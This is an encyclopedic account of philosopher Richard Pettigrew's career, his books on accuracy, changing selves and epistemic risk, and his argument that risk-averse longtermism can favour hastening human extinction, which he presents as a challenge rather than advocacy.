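# Richard Pettigrew: career, main books, and work on risk and human extinction

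## Education, posts and honours, 1999 to 2026

Richard Pettigrew is a British philosopher who studies what makes beliefs and choices rational when people are uncertain of the facts. He works mainly in formal epistemology, the part of the theory of knowledge that uses mathematics, and in decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values should combine into choices. He has written three research monographs and a paper in which he argues that longtermism (the view that the most urgent priorities are securing a long future and improving the lives in it) can favour human extinction. He offers the argument as a challenge to longtermists and does not advocate extinction.

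Pettigrew spent most of his career at the University of Bristol. In 2026 the University of Oxford appointed him Wykeham Professor of Logic, a chair that comes with a fellowship of New College. The college announced in *Professor Richard Pettigrew appointed Wykeham Professor of Logic* that he would take up the chair in October 2026. Leiter Reports, a blog about the philosophy profession, reported his acceptance on 21 May in *Pettigrew from Bristol to Oxford* (2026).

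The professorship dates from 1859, and its holder must teach and research the problems, theories and history of logic. Timothy Williamson held it from 2000 to 2023. The University of Oxford's advertisement, *Wykeham Professorship of Logic* (2025), invited candidates from across theoretical analytic philosophy. Pettigrew writes mostly about uncertainty, but he began as a logician.

### From Scotland to a thesis on finite sets

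Pettigrew grew up on the Scottish coast east of Edinburgh. He told Richard Marshall, in the interview *Credence what to do when we're not certain*, that a school English teacher led him to philosophy by giving him *Sophie's World*, Jostein Gaarder's novel about the history of Western philosophy. Until then he had been thinking of studying piano, acting, English literature, art history or mathematics. He would have taken philosophy alone, but he very much wanted to go to Oxford, which teaches it only with other subjects, so he applied for mathematics and philosophy. Nobody from his school had applied to Oxford or Cambridge before. He had no idea which college to name, and a computer assigned him to Brasenose.

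Pettigrew studied for his BA at Oxford from 1999 to 2003, then moved to Bristol for an MA in philosophy (2003 to 2004) and a PhD in mathematical logic (2004 to 2008), according to the curriculum vitae on his Academia Europaea page. The University of Bristol lists his thesis as *Natural, Rational, and Real Arithmetic in a Finitary Theory of Finite Sets*, supervised by P. Welch.

The thesis concerns the foundations of arithmetic. Mathematicians usually build the natural numbers inside a set theory that assumes at least one infinite set. J. P. Mayberry, also at Bristol, had proposed a theory without that assumption, Euclidean Arithmetic, in which every set is finite, meaning that removing anything from it leaves a strictly smaller set. Infinite sets break this rule, since there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. In the nineteenth century Richard Dedekind proved that any two structures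 that behave like the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on are copies of each other, which is why people can speak of *the* natural numbers. This theorem fails in Euclidean Arithmetic. Mayberry and Pettigrew (2007), in *Natural Number Arithmetic in the Theory of Finite Sets*, showed that number systems in the theory come in different lengths, some of which cannot be compared. Adding or multiplying numbers may always give a result inside one system but not inside another, and no system has enough numbers to count every finite set.

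Much of this depends on induction, the rule that a statement holds for every number if it holds for the first and, whenever it holds for one number, also holds for the next. Ordinary arithmetic takes induction as an axiom. Mayberry and Pettigrew instead proved it from facts about sets, but only for statements that do not generalise over all sets at once. They saw this limit as an advantage of the theory, because it reveals distinctions that cannot be drawn when induction is an axiom.

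For some years afterwards Pettigrew kept publishing on the philosophy of mathematics. He wrote on Aristotle's account of geometry and, with Øystein Linnebo, on whether category theory, a general theory of structures and the mappings between them, could replace set theory as a foundation. He also defended instrumental nominalism, roughly the view that using mathematics in science doesn't require believing that numbers exist.

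### Degrees of belief and how to choose with them

Pettigrew became interested in belief before his doctorate. In *Epistemic Utility Theory*, an interview on the Imperfect Cognitions blog, he said the interest began in his Masters year, when he read "A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism", a 1998 paper by the philosopher James Joyce.

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, measured from 0 to 1. Someone who is 95% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.95 in rain. Probabilism is the norm that credences should obey the laws of probability. Under these laws, a logical truth has a credence of 1, a contradiction has a credence of 0, and when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Someone who is 90% confident of rain tomorrow and 50% confident of a dry day breaks these laws, because the two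 figures should add up to 100%.

A second norm, conditionalization, governs learning. In an example Pettigrew gave Marshall, a friend has picked a whole number from 1 to 4, and your credences in 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 50%, 20%, 25% and 5%. The friend then tells you the number is odd. You divide the 25% you had placed on 2 and 4 between 1 and 3 in proportion to their existing credences, two to one, which brings them to about 67% and 33%. Philosophers who accept both norms are called Bayesians.

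The traditional argument for obeying the laws of probability, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that credences that break them commit you to bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose your credence that the friend's number is 1 or 2 is 0.6, but your credence that it is 1, 2 or 3 is only 0.5. You should then be willing to pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if the number is 1 or 2. You should also be willing to accept 50p for a bet on which you must pay out £1 if the number is 1, 2 or 3. Taking both bets leaves you 10p down before the number is revealed. If it is 1 or 2, you win £1 and pay out £1, so you stay 10p down. If it is 3, you pay out £1 and are £1.10 down. If it is 4, neither bet pays out and you are still 10p down.

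Pettigrew accepts that this exposes a flaw, but he doubts that it is the deepest one. The bets show that such credences guide action badly, but they don't explain what is wrong with the credences as a representation of the world. He thinks representing the world is their more basic role, because we consult our credences before acting to find out how things stand. Joyce had tried to supply the missing argument by asking how close credences come to the truth, without considering money. Pettigrew's first monograph builds on that attempt.

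A utility is a number measuring how good an outcome is, for a person or morally. Under expected utility theory, you should multiply the utility of each of an option's possible outcomes by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest sum. Suppose you can have 49 units of utility for certain, or a gamble with an even chance of 100 units or nothing. The gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so the theory requires you to gamble.

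Many people would rather have the safe 49. If the units were pounds, expected utility theory could easily allow for this preference, because a second fifty pounds may do a person less good than the first. But the units are utilities, which already measure how good each outcome is. Someone who still prefers the safe option is giving extra weight to the possibility of ending up with nothing, which is not allowed under expected utility theory. Pettigrew considers in much of his work whether it is also irrational.

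The two halves meet in what he calls epistemic utility theory. Decision theory, as he described it to Marshall, is more general than a theory of action. It is a way to work out which options are rational, given their values in different states of the world. The options might be careers or medical treatments, but they might also be sets of credences, or degrees of belief, which are valued for how well they represent the world rather than for their ordinary utility.

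### Collaborators

Much of this research is joint work, and Pettigrew gives abstracts for most of it in *Publications*. The earliest major collaboration on credence was with Hannes Leitgeb. In two 2010 papers, they derived the two core tenets of Bayesianism from the norm that one ought to minimise the inaccuracy of one's beliefs. They also argued that a person who follows this norm can avoid certain dilemmas only if the measure of inaccuracy is quadratic, meaning that it squares the gap between a credence and the truth.

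With R. A. Briggs, Pettigrew turned to how people should learn from evidence. They showed that if someone's plan for responding to evidence departs from conditionalization, there is another set of starting credences and another plan that together are certain to be more accurate. With Robert Williams, who publishes as J. R. G. Williams, he worked on how to measure the value of credences. Their work develops a suggestion by Ramsey about calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right.

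Pettigrew wrote "Choosing How to Choose" (2025) with Catrin Campbell-Moore and Jason Konek. The paper is about whether a person who follows a given decision theory would, by that theory's own standards, choose to follow it. He and Lee Elkin wrote the short book *Opinion Pooling* (2025), on ways of merging several people's opinions into one. Pettigrew has written several papers on the same problem with Jonathan Weisberg. He and Weisberg also edited an open-access handbook of formal epistemology in 2019, which they say had a budget of £0.

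### Posts, grants and honours

Pettigrew joined Bristol's philosophy department in 2008 as a British Academy Postdoctoral Fellow. He became a Lecturer in 2011, Reader in 2012 and Professor in 2014. Since 2021 he has also been a visiting professor at Northeastern University in Boston.

Pettigrew's grants follow his changes of subject fairly closely. After the three-year postdoctoral fellowship, he received a one-year fellowship from the Arts and Humanities Research Council in 2011 and a Starting Grant from the European Research Council in 2013 for a project on the foundations and applications of epistemic utility theory. The Starting Grant paid for a team that included Konek, Ben Levinstein, Chris Burr and Pavel Janda. Patricia Rich and Greg Gandenberger joined when Konek and Levinstein left for other posts. Pettigrew received a Leverhulme Trust fellowship in 2017, when he began his project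 on choosing when one's values will change. He held a British Academy Mid-Career Fellowship in 2021 and won a three-year Leverhulme grant in 2024. The University of Bristol's page *Professor Richard Pettigrew* lists a project on credence and chance in quantum theories, also three years long, that started in March 2024. It also lists a 2019 collaboration between mathematicians and poets.

He has edited formal epistemology for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the discipline's main online reference work, since 2012. He became an area editor of the journal *Ergo* in 2013 and its managing editor in 2025, and he has edited epistemology for the journal *Thought* since 2023.

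Most of Pettigrew's honours are recent. He gave the 2025 John Locke Lectures at Oxford, titled "From a Point of View". In March 2026 he became a member of the Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy of scholars. The British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, elected him a Fellow the same year. In *Talks*, he also lists the Jack Smart Lecture at the Australian National University for July 2026 and the Jacobsen Lecture at the University of London for 2027.

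### Opening up the university

Pettigrew has argued for years that universities admit too narrow a range of people. In 2013 he and colleagues at Bristol designed and ran a foundation year in the arts, which gives people without traditional qualifications a way into higher education, according to the British Academy's *Professor Richard Pettigrew FBA*. He later wrote about it with two of those colleagues, Josie McLellan and Tom Sperlinger. They rejected the idea that elite universities can make only small improvements through outreach and marginal changes to admissions, and treated participation as a question about teaching. Their book *Who Are Universities For?* (2018) went much further, proposing changes to the curriculum and admissions and making part-time study the norm. Pettigrew returned to the subject on 19 February 2026 in the Daniel C. Dennett Lecture, an annual public lecture at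 Northeastern University London. According to the abstract in PhilEvents' *Lifelong Learning and the Many Aims of Higher Education*, academics tend to pick out one central aim of higher education and use it to defend something close to the present system. Pettigrew argued that higher education has many aims, that the present system serves them rather poorly, and that a better one would put lifelong learning at its centre.

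## Three books on belief and choice, 2016 to 2022

### Accuracy and the Laws of Credence

In *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, Pettigrew (2016) bases his argument for obeying the laws of probability on accuracy, as James Joyce had in 1998. Such an argument needs a basis other than betting if betting is not the main purpose of credences. Pettigrew applies epistemic utility theory, treating sets of credences as the options and scoring each set by how close it comes to the truth.

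The ideal credences are 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. A simple way to measure how far someone's credences are from the ideal is to square the gap for each one and add up the squares. Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb argued for squaring the gaps in their 2010 papers. Meteorologists had long scored weather forecasts in much the same way.

Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.6, and your credence that it will not rain is also 0.6. If it rains, the gaps between your credences and the truth are 0.4 and 0.6, and their squares add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the total is the same. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. Lower scores are better, so you can work out today that your credences are less accurate than theirs whether or not it rains.

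You can see why on a graph with the credence in rain along the bottom and the credence in no rain up the side. The two ideal points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and credences that add up to 1 lie on the straight line between them. Yours, at (0.6, 0.6), lie off the line. If you move to the nearest point on it, (0.5, 0.5), you get closer to both ends, by Pythagoras's theorem. The squared length of the move is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, which is the improvement in your score. For any finite number of propositions, every set of credences that breaks the laws of probability has an alternative that obeys them and is more accurate however the world turns out. Sets that already obey the laws have no such alternative.

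Pettigrew needs a rule of choice to get from this theorem to a norm. Under his rule, an option is irrational if some alternative is certain to do better and no other option is certain to do better than that alternative. He includes the second condition for cases like being offered any sum of money you name. A larger sum would always have been better, but it would be odd to call every answer irrational.

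The argument also depends on the measure. If you add up the gaps without squaring them, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 score 1.0, and so do 0.5 and 0.5, so the advantage disappears. Pettigrew therefore accepts only measures that are strictly proper. On such a measure, whatever probability you hold, you expect it to be less inaccurate than any other credence. Squared gaps meet this requirement, but plain gaps don't, because someone who is 70% confident of rain would expect to do best by becoming certain. Joyce and Graham Oddie defended the requirement by arguing that someone who knows the chance of rain is 70% should not be free to move to another credence without new evidence. Pettigrew prefers to derive it from conditions on how to measure distance from the ideal. Ben Levinstein challenged these conditions in a book symposium, to which Pettigrew responded in *Précis and Replies to Contributors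 for Book Symposium* (2017).

The book extends the method to three more norms, which Pettigrew listed in the abstract for a 2015 UC Irvine talk, *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*. You should plan to update by conditionalization, match your credences to the objective chances when you learn them, and spread your credences equally over all the possibilities when you have no evidence. The argument about chances replaces "more accurate however the world turns out" with "more accurate in expectation, whatever the chances are". Suppose an urn holds four balls, either one blue and three orange or three blue and one orange, so the chance of drawing blue is 1/4 or 3/4. A credence of 0.9 in blue has a worse expected score than a credence of 0.75 in both cases, so it is irrational. *Chance, Credence and Circles*, a discussion of the book, objects that this argument may be circular. The worry has at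 least some basis, since someone who doesn't already defer to the chances might not care how accurate a credence is expected to be according to them.

Pettigrew argued for the norm of equal credences using Maximin, the rule that you should choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 never score worse than 0.50, whereas 0.7 and 0.3 score a worse 0.98 if the less expected outcome occurs. Maximin is extremely cautious, and he later abandoned this argument.

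Another objection, known as the Bronfman objection, is that the accuracy argument shows that your credences are defective without showing which ones to adopt instead. In the rain example, credences of 0.505 and 0.495 also beat 0.6 and 0.6 in both cases, scoring about 0.49 or 0.51, and other measures of accuracy can favour other replacements. In a review of *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Babic (2025) replies on Joyce's behalf that the argument was meant only to identify a defect. This seems right, because you can know that your credences are defective without knowing which replacement to choose. The reply also fits Pettigrew's rule, which only identifies irrational options.

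### Choosing for Changing Selves

Pettigrew's second monograph came out of more than a decade of struggling to decide whether to adopt a child. He had seen friends become parents and start to value time with their child above time with friends, and he thought the same might happen to him. He drafted *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) while still undecided. Oxford University Press published it in December 2019, although some sources give 2020.

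In decision theory, you choose by what you value, but the theory has no rule for cases where your values will change. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, but police work offers very little self-direction, so at present the conservation job suits her better. People's values tend to adapt to their jobs, however, so if she joins the police she will probably come to value conformity more, and the work will then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. In another example, a writer knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards above what the novel could meet.

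Pettigrew rejects the suggestions that a person's utilities never really change and that there is one true set of values to discover. In a later essay, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes himself as a collective of different selves with different values. A choice that affects all of them is something like a group decision. For each possible outcome, you take a weighted average of the utilities that your past, present and future selves assign to it. You then choose the option with the highest expected utility, using these averages and your present credences.

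He averages the utilities but not the credences because all your selves want their credences to be accurate, and your present credences can already take account of what you know about the others' opinions. Your selves share no such goal in their values. If you were choosing for a committee, its members could complain if you considered only your own tastes, but not if you relied on your own best-informed view of the facts.

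Suppose a job is worth 2 to you now and would be worth 10 to the person you would become by taking it, while staying put is worth 6 to both selves. If your present self has weight w and your future self has weight 1 − w, the job is worth 2w + 10(1 − w), or 10 − 8w. Taking it is therefore better than staying only when w is below 0.5. For example, the job is worth 6.8 when w is 0.4, but only 5.2 when w is 0.6.

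This calculation assumes that the 2 and the 10 are on the same scale, which is controversial even when comparing selves of the same person. It also assumes you know that the job will be worth 10 to your future self. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whose work on transformative experience helped inspire the book, doubts that people can know in advance what something like parenthood will be worth to them. Pettigrew's framework treats future utilities like anything else you might be uncertain about. If you think the job might be worth either 10 or 4 to your future self, you can give each possibility a credence and continue the calculation.

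Much still depends on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew follows Derek Parfit, who argued that psychological connections between earlier and later selves often matter more than the fact that they are the same person. Pettigrew therefore holds that you should give more weight to the selves most closely connected to your present self. Selves can be connected by shared memories, beliefs and values, or by sacrifices one made that benefit another.

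The last of these explains why past selves might count at all. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly on the basis of what you wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the case of Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. He thinks Roshni could reasonably let this be the deciding factor. He compares her with Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music and studied hard so that she could support herself, but lost interest two weeks ago and turned to physics. Her earlier selves made the sacrifices that got her a place to study it, so he thinks she may give their wishes some weight too. The comparison establishes only that she may do so, not that she must, and a reader could resist it by arguing that Roshni owes something to her grandmother as a separate person.

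Weights that depend on connection can also change over time. Arif Ahmed argued against Parfit that people who care less about their more distant selves can be exploited, because they might pay for an arrangement now and later pay to undo it. Pettigrew replies that being exploitable in this way doesn't make a person irrational.

He gives more attention to an objection he attributes to Matthias Hild, that the verdict can depend on how finely you describe the outcomes. Suppose your past self was 90% sure that a job would be creative, which it valued at 10, and 10% sure that it would be routine, which it valued at 0. To that self the job was worth 9. You now think the two possibilities are equally likely. If you treat "taking the job" as a single outcome, your past self contributes a 9 to the average. But if you treat the creative job and the routine job as separate outcomes, it contributes 10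 and 0, which you weigh by your present credences to get 5. Pettigrew accepts that his proposal has this feature, but replies that one level of description is privileged and that you should do the averaging there. The finer description does look better in the job example, because it keeps your past self's values and drops its outdated opinion, but in an actual decision you would need to know how finely to describe the outcomes.

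### Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality

In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, his third book, Pettigrew argues that people with the same evidence can often rationally disagree, and by a wide margin, because they may differ in their attitudes to epistemic risk, the risk of ending up with inaccurate beliefs. He finished a draft in March 2021, and the book appeared in 2022.

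The idea comes from "The Will to Believe", an essay William James published in the 1890s. James held that we have two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors. You could be sure of believing every truth by believing everything, and sure of avoiding error by believing nothing. James thought reason alone could not settle how a person balances the two.

Thomas Kelly had applied this to plain belief, as opposed to credence. Suppose an urn holds seven purple balls and three green ones, and you are deciding whether to believe that the next ball drawn will be purple. If being right is worth 1 and being wrong is worth −1, believing has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is more than the 0 you get by withholding judgment. If being wrong is worth −3, the expected value is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and you should withhold judgment. So two people who agree about the evidence can rationally differ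 in what they believe.

Sophie Horowitz pointed out that this doesn't work for credences. On any strictly proper measure of accuracy, if the evidence makes purple 70% likely, a credence of 0.7 has the best expected score, however much you dislike error. So Pettigrew includes the attitude to risk in the rule for choosing credences instead of in the measure of accuracy. He applies the rule only to a person's starting credences, held before any evidence comes in, when there are no probabilities for calculating an expected value.

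His rule is the generalised Hurwicz criterion, which extends a proposal by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. You list an option's possible utilities from best to worst, u₁, u₂ and so on down to uₙ. You also choose weights λ₁ to λₙ, none below 0, which add up to 1. The option's score is

λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

and you choose an option with the highest score. The weights belong to positions in the ranking, whichever possibility happens to fill them. Take a gamble that pays 4, 1 or 0, and an alternative that pays 2 for certain. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 the gamble scores 2⅓ and you take it. If you reverse the weights it scores 1 and you decline. Hurwicz's original rule used only the best and worst cases, and Maximin puts all the weight on the worst.

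With just two possibilities, such as rain and no rain, the original and generalised rules coincide. Let L be the weight on the best case, and suppose your starting credences are c in the likelier-seeming possibility and 1 − c in the other. With squared error, your inaccuracy is 2(1 − c)² in the best case and 2c² in the worst. You therefore want to make

L × 2(1 − c)² + (1 − L) × 2c²

as small as possible, where c is at least 0.5. The minimum is at c = L if L is above 0.5, and at c = 0.5 otherwise. So a cautious or neutral person starts with a credence of 0.5 in rain. Someone with L = 0.75 starts with either 0.75 or 0.25, and the rule does not say which.

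People with different weights may therefore have different starting credences, and one person with risk-inclined weights may have several sets to choose from. In *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)* (2020), a blog post previewing the book, Pettigrew concludes that different starting credences, updated on the same evidence, lead to different final ones. The range of permitted starting credences depends on which weights are reasonable. If every set of weights is allowed, so is every set of starting credences that obeys the laws of probability. Pettigrew suspects that some weights are too extreme, but he has no argument for where to draw the line. His suspicion covers weights that would lead you to turn down a certain 999,998 for an option that is worth 1,000,000 in one of three possible cases and nothing in the other two, when you know nothing about how likely each case is.

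He also has to limit the rule to a single use. If someone with L = 0.75 chose a credence in rain and a credence in no rain separately, the rule would permit 0.25 each time. Those two credences break the laws of probability, and they score 0.625 whatever happens, which is worse than the 0.50 for an even split. Pettigrew's answer is to use the rule once, to choose all your starting credences together, and rely on conditionalization after that.

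The book's hardest problem concerns learning. Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, imagines being stranded on an island where the first 17 birds you see are all green. You should now expect the next one to be green. But if you began by giving every possible sequence of colours the same credence, as a risk-averse person must, seeing the 17 birds gives you no evidence about the colour of the eighteenth. Risk-inclined people can have starting credences that allow them to learn. However, the rule lets them swap those credences among the possibilities, so they may equally well start with credences on which 17 green birds make a blue one likely.

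Pettigrew discusses a small case of this, raised by Wayne Myrvold. An urn holds either one green ball and three purple, or three green and one purple, and you draw twice, replacing the ball after the first draw. If you start with equal credences in all eight combinations of contents and draws, then drawing green leaves your credence in a second green at 1/2. If you first match your credences to the chances and think the two possible contents equally likely, it rises to 5/8. Pettigrew considers a version of his rule that would guarantee this matching, but he doesn't think rationality requires it, and he accepts that a person who cannot learn from the first draw may be rational. Schwarz replies that matching the chances wouldn't be enough, because people also learn where there are no well-defined chances. Counting people who fail to learn as rational is a serious weakness in Pettigrew's view,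 since most people who think that reasonable opinions can differ don't mean to include someone who expects a blue bird because the last 17 were green.

Babic calls the book excellent but has a different worry, which is that we don't choose beliefs as we choose actions, so there may be no choice for a rule to guide. Babic would use epistemic risk to assess credences rather than to choose them. A credence of 0.9 is risky because its squared error is 0.01 if the proposition is true and 0.81 if it is false, whereas 0.5 gives 0.25 either way. Pettigrew's official claim is about which beliefs it would be rational to choose if you could, so he need not assume that anyone does. But he must still explain why conclusions about this imaginary choice should apply to people who cannot make it.

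He accepts another uncomfortable result, that someone could rationally believe a consistent conspiracy theory if they started out confident enough in it. He adds that acting on the belief could still be wrong, partly because we should consider the risk attitudes of the people our actions affect. Babic would have liked more discussion of whether there is anything wrong with the belief itself.

### Rules of choice and points of view

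In the books on accuracy and epistemic risk, Pettigrew takes rules that economists and decision theorists devised for choosing actions and applies them to credences. His conclusions differ between the two books largely because he changed the rule. Maximin requires everyone without evidence to start from equal credences, whereas the generalised Hurwicz criterion requires this of only some people.

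*Choosing for Changing Selves* is about actions, but its method for combining points of view also works for beliefs. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, Pettigrew (2018) considers two flu experts whose credences both break the laws of probability. Amira's credences that a pandemic will and will not occur are 0.5 and 0.1, and Benito's are 0.2 and 0.6. You can correct each pair by replacing it with the nearest pair that obeys the laws, measured by squared distance. This gives 0.7 and 0.3 for Amira and 0.3 and 0.7 for Benito, which average to 0.5 and 0.5. If you average the original credences first, you get 0.35 and 0.35, and correcting those also gives 0.5 and 0.5. Pettigrew proved that the order never matters when you use weighted averages and squared distance, but that it can matter when you use weighted averages with some other popular measures of distance.

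## The argument about risk and human extinction, 2022 to 2024

While writing about what cautious people should believe, Pettigrew also asked how they should try to do good. He argued that, on assumptions common among longtermists, someone moderately averse to risk should donate to a charity that hastens human extinction rather than one that prevents it. He thinks this conclusion must be wrong and presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism.

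*Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), a Cardiff University blog post, gives an early outline of the argument. It denies that we are obliged to hasten extinction and says the task is to find the flaw in the argument. Pettigrew's full draft, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), followed in January. In August he issued a working paper with different numbers and a new title, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), which the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, listed in its series. The final version (2024) appeared under the same title in the philosophy journal *The Monist*.

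### The longtermist argument

The case for longtermism starts from the number of people who may live in the future. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) note that the Earth could remain habitable for humans for another billion years. They conclude that money spent on the best ways of helping the far future does many times more expected good than money spent on bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000.

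Pettigrew's January draft illustrates this with two gifts of the same size. One goes to a malaria charity and has a 90% chance of saving ten children, who would each live another 70 years. Its expected benefit is 0.9 × 700 = 630 years of life. The other lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million billion. Since at least 9 billion billion years of human life are at stake, its expected benefit is about 9,000 years.

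This reasoning combines an axiology (an account of how good different states of the world are) with the rule that we should maximise expected goodness. Pettigrew accepts the axiology for the sake of argument but rejects the rule. He argues that consequentialism, the view that morality is about bringing about the best outcomes, gives us an aim but no method for choosing when we are unsure what our actions will lead to, so a consequentialist may use a decision theory that takes risk into account. Greaves and MacAskill disagree with him directly, since they hold that their case still holds if we are risk-averse.

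### Risk-weighted expected utility

Pettigrew uses risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak set out in 2013. In expected utility theory, the weight of an outcome is its probability. In Buchak's theory, the weight also depends on where the outcome ranks among the possible outcomes. A risk function R expresses your attitude to risk by turning each probability into a number between 0 and 1. R must be continuous and strictly increasing, with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1.

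Suppose an option has three possible outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

[R(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) − R(p₂ + p₃)]u₁ + [R(p₂ + p₃) − R(p₃)]u₂ + R(p₃)u₃

Each outcome's weight is the transformed chance of doing at least that well, minus the transformed chance of doing better. If R(x) = x, the weights equal the probabilities, which gives expected utility theory. If R(x) = x^k with k above 1, the function represents risk aversion.

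For example, an option that pays 0, 10 or 100 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected utility of 35. With R(x) = x^1.5, the weights become about 0.28, 0.55 and 0.16, and the option is worth about 22.

The working paper motivates Buchak's theory with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher choosing between two nature reserves. At one she is certain to see 49 new species, and at the other she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. She gets the same pleasure from each new species. Under Buchak's theory, she should visit the safe reserve if k is above about 1.03. A defender of expected utility theory might reply that Sheila is trying to avoid regret, which is itself a loss of utility. In the published version, she is a donor and the numbers refer to extra happy lives that would begin after her death, so she could never regret the result.

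In the January draft, Pettigrew also considers an objection about series of choices. Suppose Sheila is offered the same choice twice, but the second time the risky reserve has 100 new species exactly when the first one would have had none. Playing safe both times gets her 98 species, while taking the risk both times would get her 100 for certain. Pettigrew replies that if she knows both choices are coming, she can foresee that taking the first risk would lead her to take the second, so she will choose 100 species over 98. If she doesn't know, he thinks she is no more irrational than someone whose credences change with new evidence and whose bets before and after the change together lose money. This second reply is less convincing, because Sheila learns nothing new about the birds between her choices.

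### Two charities and four futures

In Pettigrew's model, you have a large sum of money and can either leave things as they are or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to prevent extinction and improve future lives, while the Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity.

Pettigrew considers four possible futures. In the long happy future, about 10 billion people at a time live in extraordinary pleasure for a billion years. Each year of such a life counts as one unit of utility, for a total of 10¹⁹. In the long miserable future, just as many people suffer for just as long, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. He assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so this future has a utility of −10¹⁹. The middling future covers everything from long, mediocre histories to shorter, happier ones. In the last future,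 humanity dies out within a century.

A gift to the Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000, and a gift to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. (Pettigrew writes "one in ten thousand" in his prose, but his formulas use 10⁻⁵.) The probabilities of the other three futures grow or shrink in proportion, so reducing the risk of extinction makes the long miserable future slightly more likely as well as the happy one.

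The January draft gave a different reason why work to prevent extinction might make misery more likely, which was that it could backfire. Virologists who engineer dangerous viruses to prepare for them might let one escape. People researching AI or nuclear safety might imagine the worst uses of a technology in order to guard against them, and so create blueprints for bad actors. The two later versions leave this reason out. It isn't necessary to the argument, because anything that helps humanity survive leaves room for bad futures as well as good ones.

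The last two columns below are our own calculation of what a gift to the Quiet End Foundation adds or takes away, compared with leaving things as they are.

| Future | Utility | Probability without a gift | Effect of the gift, expected utility | Effect of the gift, R(x) = x^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | −1,010 million | −4.8 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | the remainder, about 0.99 | −1.0 million | −1.5 million |
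| Near extinction | 10⁴ | 10⁻² | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| Long miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | +10.1 million | +15.2 million |
| Total | | | −1,001 million | +8.9 million |

Under expected utility theory, a gift to the Quiet End Foundation lowers expected utility by about a billion units, and a gift to the Happy Future Fund raises it by about as much. By comparison, Pettigrew estimates that saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life. With the risk function R(x) = x^1.5, the order reverses, so that the Quiet End Foundation ranks first, the status quo second and the Happy Future Fund last.

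The reversal happens mainly because risk aversion reduces the weight of the best outcome far more than it raises the weight of the worst. The long happy future's weight falls by a factor of 316, from 10⁻⁵ to about 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, while the long miserable future's weight rises only from 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The happy future therefore goes from having 100 times the miserable future's weight to having about a fifth of it.

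You can find the turning point from the same figures. The gift cuts the probabilities of the happy, middling and miserable futures by the same fraction, so you only need to compare what each contributes. After you divide out the common factors, the happy future contributes 10^(19 − 5k) and the miserable one 10¹². These are equal when 19 − 5k = 12, which gives k = 1.4. Including the middling future moves the turning point to about 1.41.

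Pettigrew describes this degree of risk aversion as moderate, which is true for ordinary gambles. Someone with k = 1.5 values a 50% chance of 100 units of utility at about 35 units. But the same person values a one-in-100,000 chance of a long happy future at less than a third of one per cent of its expected utility. The result therefore depends on how people should treat tiny chances of enormous benefits, and their attitudes to even bets are poor evidence of how they should treat such chances.

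### From the risk-averse to everyone

So far the argument applies only to people who are risk-averse themselves. Pettigrew then extends it to everyone by arguing that when our choices could harm other people, we should take their attitudes to risk into account.

In the working paper, eight climbers are roped together on a dangerous mountain. If the leader goes on, they may reach the summit, but if she falls, they will all be badly injured. They all value reaching the summit equally and fear injury equally, but three are risk-averse enough to want to turn back, while five would go on. The leader has no time to consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, although most of the group would not.

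The published version replaces the example of the climbers with one about a party held during the COVID-19 pandemic. The host can spend the budget on better air filters or better food. The food has the higher expected utility, and the host is risk-neutral, but most of the guests are cautious enough to prefer the filters. Pettigrew thinks the host should buy the filters. This example supports a weaker claim than the climbing one, because the cautious guests are in the majority.

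Buchak had already proposed a rule for such cases, the Risk Principle. Under this rule, if you don't know another person's attitude to risk, you should choose for them as if they had the most risk-averse reasonable attitude. If you do know their attitude, you should use that. Pettigrew thinks this is too strict. If there were only a one-in-a-million chance that an acquaintance would refuse a risk, he doesn't think they could fault you for taking it on their behalf. Nor does he think a government must give up nuclear power because its most cautious citizens reasonably oppose it.

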